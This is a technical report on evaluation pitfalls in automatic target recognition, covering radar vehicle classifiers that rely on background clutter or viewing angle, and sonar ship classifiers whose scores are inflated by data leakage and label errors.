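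With only two photographs per class, Grounding DINO did slightly worse than Mask R-CNN. The team suggests that a model with so many parameters needs more examples, or that better-written class names would have helped. Mask R-CNN also had the advantage of training labels that traced each vehicle's outline, while Grounding DINO's labels gave only a box. Whatever the reason, a foundation model helps least with the newest and rarest vehicles, which have the fewest photographs.

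The internet photographs probably make foundation models look more accurate than they are too, since these models learn largely from similar pictures. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large foundation models lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, especially in specialised fields. They expect a particular problem with thermal images, because models that link pictures to text have learned mainly from colour photographs, and what they have learned may not transfer well. A tank's warm engine deck is bright in a thermal image whatever its paint, and few captions on the web describe that. TNO and Systematic used colour photographs in all of these vehicle tests, so the results do not show how much a foundation model would help a thermal sight.

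## Classifiers that recognise the background or the viewing angle

Measured images have no reality gap, but a classifier trained on them can still score well by recognising the background instead of the vehicle. In MSTAR, the standard collection of measured radar images, a network can identify almost three quarters of the vehicles from images with the vehicle cut out. A much larger dataset released in 2025 has the same flaw. Classifiers also do badly when the radar points down at an angle missing from the training data, and an ordinary test score doesn't reveal either problem.

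### Shortcuts

Measured data can contain shortcuts too, for instance in the background behind the object. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, give a simple example, with 100 photographs of a tank parked on gravel and 100 of a truck parked on a meadow. A network can lower its loss by learning the shape of the tank or by learning the look of gravel. Gravel is probably easier, because it looks much the same from every side and a tank does not. The finished classifier may then call any vehicle on gravel a tank, and test photographs from the same two places would not reveal the mistake. (The popular story of a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks is undocumented.)

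### Twenty years of warnings about MSTAR

Researchers noticed the problem in MSTAR before deep networks reached the field. In *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004), Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British company QinetiQ. The QinetiQ images had off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter than MSTAR, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ATRNet-STAR*. A second paper, by Schumacher and Schiller (2005), found that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images, according to Shaya (2026) in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*. Both papers warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions.

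Peng and colleagues point out that a classifier can identify a vehicle by the ground around it because the radar often recorded all the images of one class against the same background. Every site was flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect the echoes. Nobody outside the original programme can say exactly how the link between class and background arose, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

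Later studies measured how much classifiers rely on background clutter. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter in the test images of a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Blanking out the vehicle instead lowered it only slightly further, to 27%. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, from Cranfield University, cites good scores on images with the target hidden as a reason for building a new dataset.

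Blanking out the clutter exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a classifier that was not trained on vehicles against a black background may fail because of the blackness itself. Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter in MSTAR's test images with other real clutter from the same radar, and the accuracy of six ordinary networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Each network lost more accuracy when the team blanked the clutter out, so the unfamiliar black background explains only part of that loss.

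### Dividing the credit between vehicle and ground

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the clutter contributes to a correct answer. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. Here the result is the network's score for the correct class, and the contributors are the image regions containing the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter.

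The calculation starts with all three regions replaced by faint noise. It then restores them one at a time and records how much the score rises with each. The rise depends on the order, because a region adds less if another has already settled the answer. The Shapley value of a region is its average rise over all possible orders. For n regions, with v(S) as the score when only the regions in S are visible, the value of region i is

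Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose the classifier's score is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with the vehicle alone, 3 with the clutter alone and 1 with the shadow alone. It is 9 with vehicle and clutter, 6 with vehicle and shadow, 5 with clutter and shadow, and 12 with the whole image. The three parts can be added in six orders. The clutter adds 3 in the two orders where it comes first, 5 when it comes second after the vehicle, 4 when it comes second after the shadow, and 6 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, (3 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4.5, or 37.5% of the total.

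The real figures were similar. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, scored 98.2% on the test images, with 50% of the credit going to the clutter and 27% to the vehicle. The exact shares depend on the replacement noise and on the region outlines, which were computed from 3D models. The outlines don't always fit the images, but an error of a few pixels could hardly account for half the credit.

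Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is 20 log₁₀ of the vehicle's mean brightness divided by the clutter's. The ratio differed between classes, but each class had much the same ratio in training and testing, so a network could narrow down the class from the clutter's brightness. The team removed this cue by giving every training image a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB. For example, if an image at 17 dB was assigned 12 dB, its clutter was made 10^(5/20), or about 1.8, times as bright. The clutter then had less influence on the classification, but the larger networks still relied on it, apparently on its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

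### Taking the vehicle out of the image

MSTAR is old and small, and a more varied dataset might not have the same flaw. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology released ATRNet-STAR, which they intended to replace it. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Recording took eight people six months, and labelling then took 14 people about four months. The published total of 194,324 includes each image in two coordinate systems, so only about 97,000 are distinct.

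Shaya tested both datasets in 2026. The preprint has a single author and has not yet passed peer review, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the code and the drafting. But the code is public, and the experiment is easy to repeat.

Shaya trained networks on four versions of the images. The first is the whole image. In the background-only version, a square centred on the vehicle is black, and in the vehicle-only version, everything outside that square is black. The fourth contains no radar data, only a map of where the square lies, and is a control for the square's position. ATRNet-STAR's vehicles sit off centre, so if buses tended to sit on the left, for example, the square's position would help to identify them. The square can't reveal a vehicle's size, because it is the same size throughout each experiment. Each network was tested on images masked in the same way as its training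 images, which avoids the unfamiliar blank area that Belloni's experiment introduced.

The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
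| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR result is hard to explain by anything except the ground. Each image covers 38.4 by 38.4 metres, and the black square covers the central 28.8 metres, which leaves a frame less than 5 metres wide. With a smaller square, 19.2 metres across, accuracy was 74.9%. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long, so the tips of some shadows may extend beyond the smaller square. But accuracy did not drop sharply with the larger square, as it would have if those tips had been the main cue.

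The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is less reliable. If a pixel is about as wide as the radar's resolution of 12 to 15 cm, the 80-pixel square covers only 10 to 12 metres, and the end of a long truck or the tip of a shadow could remain visible. The standard test also splits the images randomly between training and testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring headings are near-duplicates. A random split puts some of them on both sides, so the network may partly have recognised the exact patch of ground it was trained on. Vehicle placement explains very little of the result, since the mask position alone gave 5.2%.

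These figures measure how much information the ground contains. A network trained on whole images could in principle ignore the ground and still score highly using the vehicle alone. Only testing the network on a different scene can show whether it ignores the ground.

### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR has an official test for classifiers that rely on the background. The training images come from the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the test images come from the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. With the background blacked out, the score on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, with gains in all three.

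Hiding the background of an image can raise accuracy because a network adds up evidence from the whole image. Suppose a van's echoes contribute 2 points in favour of "van" over "pickup". In the training scenes, the soil where the van stood contributes another 3, so the network correctly chooses "van" by 5 points. In the city, the pavement happens to resemble the ground where the pickup stood and contributes 3 points to "pickup", so the network wrongly chooses "pickup" by 1 point. Without the background, the van's 2 points would have been enough for the right answer.

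But the shortcut accounts for only a small part of the failure. Blacking out the background recovered 8 of the 74 points lost in the move to new scenes. Liu and colleagues note that nearby buildings can block the pulses on their way to a vehicle, and that echoes from treetops can overlap the vehicle's echoes in the image. Both change the vehicle's own signature. The "vehicle only" images also contain a lot of ground, because the typical box around a vehicle fills only about a third of the square. Headings may also matter. The drone recorded the training scenes at intervals of about 30 degrees and the city at intervals of 5 degrees, so many of the city images show views missing from the training set. But accuracy was about the same in the factory scene, where the interval was also 30 degrees.

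Liu and colleagues' own baselines are just as low. Their ten networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the new scenes, although the best of the ten had scored 96.4% on the standard test. The team suspected interference from the background, and Shaya's masking is the first direct measurement of it on this dataset. Liu's ConvNeXt, trained with a different recipe, scored 16.5%, six points below Shaya's. That gap is almost as large as the 8 points gained by hiding the background, but Shaya measured the gain by comparing networks trained in the same way, so the difference in recipes doesn't affect it. Shaya took the vehicles' positions from the dataset's labels, while a program in the field would have to find the vehicle before it could black out everything else.

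### A radar foundation model relies on the ground more

Pretraining on radar images might help, since a network pretrained only on photographs has not been trained on radar echoes. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name as a first step towards a foundation model for radar target recognition. The model learned from about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. Its training program hides parts of each image and adjusts the network to fill them in.

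Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X and repeated the masking tests. On whole images, it scored 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR, almost the same as ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, which is 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt. SARATR-X was better at using the ground to classify images, but the whole-image scores did not show this difference.

Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a network about terrain. This is untested but plausible, because a vehicle covers only about a tenth of an MSTAR image, so most of what the network learns to fill in is grass. Another possibility is that the pretraining images, which came from existing public datasets, included MSTAR's own backgrounds. That could not easily explain the 4 points on ATRNet-STAR, which was released after SARATR-X.

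On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with whole images and 26.1% with the vehicle alone. Both scores are lower than ConvNeXt's, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order on whole images, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. The ranking therefore seems to depend on how the developer fine-tunes the models, and neither handles a new scene well. The extra reliance on the background is a firmer result because it appeared in every run on both datasets, although it comes from one foundation model fine-tuned in one way.

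### Gaps in the viewing angle

A classifier can also depend on the angle from which the radar recorded its training images. MSTAR's standard test barely tests this dependence, because the training and test images differ by only two degrees in depression angle. ATRNet-STAR includes four depression angles, which allow much larger differences.

Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles and tested each network on the angles left out. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle, however many angles they came from. Otherwise, a network trained on three angles would also have had three times as many images as a network trained on one, and nobody could tell whether the extra angles or the extra images had helped.

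Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle.

More training angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks with one, two and three training angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Training only at 30 degrees gave 71.0% when the test angle was 45 degrees, and adding images from 60 degrees, on the other side of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Adding images from 15 degrees instead lowered the score to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful images.

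The gap does not cost the same everywhere. Between 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy was 71% to 72% in both directions, but no network scored above 41.6% at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflectors all change fastest at steep angles. Layover happens because a radar places each echo according to its distance. The roof of a van is closer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so the roof appears shifted towards the radar. For a vehicle of height h and a depression angle θ, the shift on the ground is h × tan θ and the shadow is h / tan θ long. A vehicle 2 metres high gives

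| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of the roof |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

Changes in layover and shadow length can explain only part of the pattern. Layover changes fastest at steep angles and shadow length at shallow ones. The shadow changes by 4 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, which fits the lower accuracy between those two angles (55% to 59%). But the two lengths change no more between 45 and 60 degrees than between 30 and 45, and accuracy between 45 and 60 degrees was still only 42% to 50%. Something else must make the steepest angle hard, perhaps the change in the strongest reflectors, which Shaya did not test.

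A larger training set from the same angle did not close the gap. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on nearly three times as many images, all from 15 degrees. It scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. Shaya's network, trained on the smaller set from 15 degrees, scored 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4%. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the extra images seem to have helped at 30 degrees and made no difference at 60.

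A vehicle's heading matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on headings from 0 to 60 degrees and tested them on all the others, and the networks scored between 14.9% and 29.0%. ConvNeXt did best on the neighbouring sector from 300 to 360 degrees (36.6%) and worst on the sector from 240 to 300 degrees (10.6%). It scored higher, 19.9%, on the sector directly opposite the training headings, presumably because a vehicle has much the same outline from behind as from in front.

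### When only some vehicles are missing

Armed forces compare radar images with a library of known vehicles, and such a library probably covers some vehicles better than others. A developer can record its own army's vehicles from any angle, but may have images of an adversary's vehicle from only one flight.

Shaya imitated this by training networks on images from two depression angles and testing them on images from the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicles had training images at both angles, and the other ten had them only at the first. Every vehicle had the same total number of training images. Shaya repeated the experiment with a different ten each time, so that each vehicle lacked training images at the second angle once. The table compares the results for vehicles when they lacked those images with the earlier results, where no vehicle had training images at the test angle.

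| Training angle of the missing vehicles → test angle | Accuracy when every vehicle is missing | Accuracy on missing vehicles when the others are present | Accuracy on the vehicles present | Missing vehicles named as one of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

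Completing the library for most vehicles made the classifier worse at recognising the rest. At the largest gap, its accuracy on the missing vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. It identified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 vehicles in the library and only 1.5% as one of the other nine missing vehicles. About 98% of its errors on these images therefore named a library vehicle, compared with 77% if the errors had been spread evenly over the other 39 vehicles.

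According to Shaya, the classifier uses the viewing angle itself as a shortcut. During training, every image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the same 30 vehicles. A long roof shift and a short shadow therefore counted as evidence against the other ten, whatever the vehicle looked like. An operator would probably not suspect this, because the classifier works fairly well on the 30 vehicles at the same angle.

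Shaya calls these answers confident but publishes no confidence scores. The networks also had no "unknown" class, so they had to name a vehicle for every image, and a classifier that could reject an image might do better. Shaya instead suggests using the recorded geometry to send an image to an analyst when the angle gap is large. The experiment covers only three pairs of angles and civilian vehicles. A family car and a minibus may be easier or harder to tell apart than two tanks, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for military libraries, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of vehicle.

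Simulated images could fill the gaps, but if the developer simulates only the missing vehicles, the network could rely on traces of the simulator, as may have happened with the lobster traps. Also simulating some views of the vehicles already in the library should make this less likely.

### Whether the remedies work on new scenes

MSTAR's standard test can't show whether a remedy for the background shortcut works. The ground helps a classifier on that test, so a remedy that makes the classifier ignore the ground should leave the score unchanged or lower it slightly. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a standard brightness threshold to isolate the vehicle in each image before classifying it. For a small network called A-ConvNet, this lowered accuracy on the standard test from 98.1% to 94.9%. When they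 trained the network on three vehicles at one grassland site and tested it at two others, the same treatment raised accuracy from 69.1% to 85.3%.

Segmentation, or cutting the vehicle out of the image, depends on an accurate outline. Peng and colleagues compared two kinds of outline on test images with swapped clutter. A classifier's accuracy did not fall with outlines computed from 3D models, but it fell 41 points with outlines from an automatic method. The accurate outlines are of little use in practice, because choosing the right 3D model requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

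Peng and colleagues proposed background swapping instead. Their program copies each training image, replaces the clutter in the copy with noise or blank space, and penalises the network when its internal representations of the original and the copy differ. The six networks trained this way lost less than 5 points when the team inserted real clutter into the test images, compared with 48 to 73 points for ordinary networks. Three of the six still lost 17 to 22 points when the team made the clutter 3 dB stronger, as damp ground or taller grass might well do.

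This is good evidence that the networks stopped relying on the grass, but it doesn't test them on new scenes. The inserted clutter came from the same radar programme, and the vehicles' echoes were recorded on the original field. Different ground would also change the echoes that bounce off both the vehicle and the ground, and swapping the background doesn't reproduce that change.

The evidence for causal regularisation is weaker. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that weights each internal feature, intended to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress those of the background. The extra term in the loss rewards weights that lead to the correct class but does not identify which features belong to the vehicle, so in a dataset where the ground predicts the class, training could reward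 weights that favour the ground. The method raised one network's accuracy on the standard MSTAR test from 92.8% to 98.6% and also helped with a steeper depression angle and with other individual T-72s. Dong and colleagues did not test it on new scenes.

The grassland experiment came from work on a larger method called HDANet. It trains a network to outline the vehicle while classifying it, so the network learns where the vehicle is and doesn't need to be given an outline once trained. It also trains the network to represent differently altered copies of an image in the same way. HDANet scored 94.8% at the new grassland sites, compared with 67% to 85% for the other methods tested. It is the only one of these remedies with a result on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, where it scored highest of Liu and colleagues' ten baselines but got only 33.6% of answers right.

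The two tests differ in almost every way. One has 3 classes on open grass, and the other has 40 classes among buildings and trees. But a developer who had seen only the 94.8% result would have had little reason to expect the 33.6%. Good results on a different field of grass don't show that a method will work on a street.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes separating the vehicle from clutter inside the network, without training on outlines. Shaya plans to compare three methods: dimming the background in steps, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising attention outside the vehicle's box. Each will be judged by how well it works when the scene changes. Simulation is more direct, because a simulator can put every vehicle on every kind of ground and recompute the echoes between the two. Camus and colleagues did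 this with nine surfaces, but the only measured images they published results for were MSTAR's. ATRNet-STAR's new scenes would be a much harder test, but the developer would first need 3D models of its 40 vehicles.

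## Test sets that overlap with training data or carry wrong labels

One network scored 89% on a collection of ship recordings when the training and test clips overlapped, but 42% when they came from different ships. Engineers use the term data leakage for information shared between training and test data that makes a test score too high. Wrong labels also distort scores, and some make a classifier look better than it is.

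### How one passage ends up on both sides

Passive sonar classifiers learn from hydrophone (underwater microphone) recordings of passing ships. DeepShip, a widely used public collection, has 609 readable recordings that average just under five minutes. Developers cut recordings into short clips to get many examples of equal length. An average DeepShip recording yields about 55 five-second clips. If developers then randomly assign 80% of all clips to the training set, a typical test clip comes from a recording that also supplied more than 40 training clips.

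Clips cut from one recording of a tanker's passage share the same hull, engine speed, water conditions and hydrophone. They also all carry the label "tanker", so if some are used for training and others for testing, a network can classify a test clip by matching it to the recording. The test then measures whether the network can recognise a ship from its training data, and a high score is little evidence that it can recognise other tankers.

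Networks easily match clips from the same recording. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 networks pretrained on speech, birdsong and other sounds. For one of them, BEATS, DeepShip clips were ranked by how similar the network's internal representations of them were. Clips of the same ship type ranked above other clips only slightly more often than chance (an AUC of 0.61), while the AUC for clips from the same recording was 0.90. The other networks showed the same pattern. A simple classifier trained on the BEATS representations still identified the ship type in 65.4% of clips from later recordings, so the representations contain information about ship type, but it is less prominent than information about the recording.

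### The same network with and without leakage

In *UniqueShip* (2026), Hashemi, Stout and colleagues at the US software company Kitware measured how much leakage adds to a score. DARPA funded the work. Their new dataset, also called UniqueShip, contains 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships and 977 hours of background sound, recorded between 2016 and 2023. They follow three rules when splitting it. All clips of one ship, identified by the number its radio transponder broadcasts, go into the same set. So do all background clips from one day. The third rule is that anyone who publishes a dataset should also publish the split.

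The team applied these rules to DeepShip and to VTUAD, a smaller collection from 2017, and compared the results with random splits. For each comparison it trained Swin, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on five different splits. Swin can process sound because the team first turned each clip into a mel spectrogram. This is a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which brightness shows the strength of the sound. The mel scale imitates human hearing by spacing frequencies according to

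mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700), with f in hertz.

The range from 100 to 200 Hz takes up almost seven times as much of the picture as the range from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz. This suits ship recordings, because ships' engines and propellers make their most distinctive sounds at low frequencies.

| Collection | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy with ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip (4 classes) | 71.0% ± 2.9 | 58.8% ± 7.7 |
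| VTUAD (5 classes) | 88.8% ± 0.3 | 41.6% ± 6.9 |
| UniqueShip (5 classes) | 82.6% ± 0.4 | 66.5% ± 1.2 |

Scores fell far more on VTUAD than on DeepShip, largely because the team split the two datasets differently. For DeepShip, it randomly assigned whole recordings, so leakage came only from ships that appeared in more than one recording. For VTUAD, it randomly assigned one-second clips, which is apparently how VTUAD's published split works too. Swin scored 89.3% on that split, so a developer who uses the files as supplied gets the inflated score. VTUAD is also small. The version tested has 93 ships, only five of them tankers, so a test set with a tenth of the ships may contain a single tanker.

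Leakage can change which network looks best and therefore which one a developer picks. On UniqueShip, a network called ViT beat another, Swin, by about one point with leakage but trailed it by 1.5 points without leakage. Both differences are small, and the second is within the spread between splits.

The spreads in the table also show how little a large number of clips can be worth. A tenth of DeepShip contains about 3,400 five-second clips. If their results were independent, accuracy would vary by less than one point between test sets of that size. The observed spread of 7.7 points is what independent clips would produce if there were only n of them, where

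√(0.588 × 0.412 / n) = 0.077, so n ≈ 41.

A test set with a tenth of DeepShip's 265 ships contains about 27 ships, so its results vary more like those from a few dozen examples than a few thousand. Five splits give only a rough estimate of this spread, and part of it comes from differences in training.

Errors cluster this way because some ships are harder to classify than others. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict whether Swin would get a clip right, using only details about the ship and the recording. Always predicting "right" was correct 61.7% of the time. Using the ship's distance from the hydrophone raised this to only 61.8%, while using the ship's identity raised it to about 77%.

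### Keeping recordings, dates or ships apart

Some researchers had already taken precautions of varying strictness. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Xie, Ren and Xu, 2024) and *DEMONet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept all clips from one recording on the same side of the split. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues, 2025) trained on DeepShip recordings made up to November 2017 and tested on later ones. Almost 60% of its test clips came from ships absent from the training set.

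| What the DeepShip split kept apart | Work | Clip length | Best test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 30 s | 80.5% |
| Recordings | Xie, Ren and Xu, 2024 | 30 s | 79.6% |
| Recordings | Hashemi and colleagues, 2026 | 5 s | 71.0% |
| Dates | Hummel and colleagues, 2026 | 10 s | 65.4% |
| Dates | Hummel and colleagues, 2025 | 2 s | 63.1% |
| Ships | Hashemi and colleagues, 2026 | 5 s | 58.8% |

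Scores fall as the separation between training and test data gets stricter. The two studies by Xie and colleagues separate recordings as a precaution, but the UniqueShip study treats that split as leaky because the same ship can appear in both sets on different days. Xie, Ren and Xu chose their test recordings by hand to limit similarity, so their overlap may be smaller. Only the two rows from Hashemi and colleagues come from the same network and clip length, so the other score gaps have more than one cause.

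Longer clips probably explain part of the lead at the top of the table. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on five-second DeepShip clips from unseen recordings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.620 for single clips. Combining the predictions for all clips from a recording raised it to 0.697.

The same team tried to repeat a published result of 95.1% on DeepShip, keeping training and test recordings separate as the original paper described. Its network reached 99.5% on the training clips and 62.1% on the held-out ones. The original paper leaves out several details of the method, so leakage is only one possible explanation for the 33-point gap between the published result and the held-out score.

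ShipsEar, a collection of 90 recordings from the Atlantic coast of Spain, shows a similar contrast. Soti and colleagues scored 99.1% on a widely available version with a fixed split into five-second clips. They warn against trusting that figure because the clips can't be traced back to their recordings and because they had used the test clips to choose settings. Yan and colleagues, whom they cite, kept the training and test recordings separate and scored 64% with a standard network and 70% with their own method. On the fixed split, a much simpler classifier, given only the mean and standard deviation of the sound level at each frequency, did almost as well as the network, with an F1 of 0.988, so an average spectrum may be enough to recognise a recording.

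### The same passage filed twice

Keeping training and test recordings apart works only if the catalogue lists each ship passage once. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, checked this for IARA, another public collection, by comparing the sound itself. His program removed the ship's tones and the rise and fall in loudness as it passed, then compared the remaining background texture. He counted two files as one passage if their textures matched closely, or if their textures matched moderately and their waveforms were also similar. The rule found all 11 known duplicate pairs, rejected 70 matches suggested by the catalogue data, and found 72 that those data had missed.

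Tyagi tested whether an individual ship could be recognised by ranking earlier recordings by their similarity to a new one. With 115 recordings of 40 ships, the right ship came first in 41% of searches. An audit found that 16 of the recordings were redundant, and removing them lowered the figure to 25%. An older technique that matches tones fell from 47% to 26%, so removing duplicates affected the results far more than the choice between the two methods. Tyagi's employer has applied for a patent on the first method, but this finding lowers his result.

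He also found leakage through the recording equipment. The AUC for ShipsEar ships was 0.857 when he searched ShipsEar and IARA together, but fell to 0.560, barely above guessing, when he compared ShipsEar recordings only with each other. In the combined search, ShipsEar recordings had matched partly because they shared a harbour and a hydrophone. The test had only 14 searches, but the drop is large.

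The right split between training and test data depends on what the classifier is for. A navy that wants to recognise a particular submarine again needs earlier recordings of it in the training data, so that submarine has to appear in both sets. The test recording must then come from a separate encounter, preferably on another day and with another sensor. To find out whether a classifier can recognise the type of an unfamiliar submarine, the developer has to test it on submarines that are absent from the training data.

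### More ships or more hours

Removing the leakage let Hashemi and colleagues measure whether adding ships or adding recording time helps more. When they held recording time at five hours per class, each doubling of the number of ships added 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. When they kept all 3,175 ships and varied the recording time, up to about 42 hours per class, each doubling of the time added 0.8 to 1.3 points. The number of training steps stayed roughly the same as recording time increased, so the gain from extra hours did not come from longer training.

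Doubling variety helps two to three times as much here as doubling quantity, which fits the earlier sonar results, where more echoes did not make up for too few kinds of water. Even so, at 2.5 points per doubling, a gain of ten points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many ships. At one point per doubling, the same gain would take about a thousand times as much recording time. Both figures assume that the trend continues beyond the range tested.

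The trend may not hold from one collection to another. The UniqueShip subset has 12 times as many ships as DeepShip, or about 3.6 doublings, so the trend would predict accuracy about nine points higher. Without the background clips, which are easy, Swin got 61.7% of the UniqueShip clips right, only three points more than on DeepShip. The two test sets contain different ships, and those in UniqueShip may be harder to classify because they are more varied.

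A navy has less room to add variety. If a class of submarine has ten boats, no amount of recording will produce an eleventh.

### Merchant ships in one strait

DeepShip, VTUAD and UniqueShip all come from hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver. When Hashemi and colleagues test Swin on new ships, the recordings still come from the same strait and the same model of hydrophone. Tyagi trained his method on IARA and ShipsEar, then tested it on ships recorded in that strait. It did no better than chance on seven ships that the network had never trained on, and further training on 90 other ships from the strait did not help. The test included only 17 searches, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

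The ships are also civilian. They broadcast their identity and pass within 2 km of the hydrophone, and UniqueShip leaves out recordings in which two ships are that close at once. A submarine is quieter, stays further away and may be near other traffic. The 66.5% is therefore not an estimate for naval use, and the figure for submarines could well be lower.

The risk of leakage carries over more directly. A navy is likely to have many hours of recordings of its own few boats, and perhaps one or two recordings of a foreign class. Training and test sets drawn at random from such a collection overlap heavily. If the navy has recorded only one boat of a class, it cannot split the data by boat, because one of the sets would lack that class. It can still put different encounters with the boat in each set, but the score then applies to that boat and not to its class.

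### Where the labels come from

To label thousands of hours of ship noise without listening to it, dataset makers take each ship's identity and type from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio messages in which merchant ships broadcast who and where they are. For UniqueShip, a program labels a recording with a ship's type if that ship was within 2 km of the hydrophone and no other was within 4 km, and labels it "background" if no ship was within 8 km. Between messages, the program estimates each ship's position by assuming it moved in a straight line at constant speed.

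This program cannot detect a boat that does not broadcast, so the boat's noise can be labelled as another ship or as "background". Hashemi and colleagues discarded supposed background periods longer than 22 hours after finding many ships in them. When the messages gave one ship several types, they kept only the clips with its most frequent type. This makes each ship's labels consistent, but it doesn't correct the label of a ship that always broadcasts the wrong type. They acknowledge that some empty or mislabelled clips remain.

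A correct AIS type can also be a poor label for sound. Hummel and colleagues (2025) note that the types overlap acoustically, and suggest classes based on propeller blade count, ship size and engine type. Swin most often confused cargo ships with tankers, which may have similar engines and hulls.

Some objects never get a reliable label. In IARA, 308 recordings, about a sixth of the files Tyagi started with, are of ships that no one identified. He left them out, as most developers would. But unidentified vessels may matter most to a navy, and a test set without them doesn't measure performance on them.

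A contractor or soldier has to judge a vehicle's type from photographs or combat footage. If one labeller enters "T-72" for a burnt hull under a net because most tanks in the area are T-72s, a second labeller with the same picture may well make the same guess.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Random label errors lower the measured accuracy. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy, e the share of wrong test labels and K the number of classes. Suppose that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 other classes, and that the label errors have nothing to do with the classifier's errors. The test then counts an answer as correct in two cases. Either the classifier and the label are both right, or both are wrong and happen to agree:

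measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (K − 1).

With a = 0.95, e = 0.05 and K = 5, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0006, or about 0.903. The classifier seems to make almost twice as many errors as it actually makes. A perfect classifier would score only 0.95 on the same test, so a score of 0.99 would be a warning sign.

If the developer knows e, the formula can be turned round:

a = (measured accuracy − e / (K − 1)) / (1 − eK / (K − 1)).

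Random errors also leave the ranking of classifiers intact on average. In this example, they shrink every difference in accuracy by about 6%.

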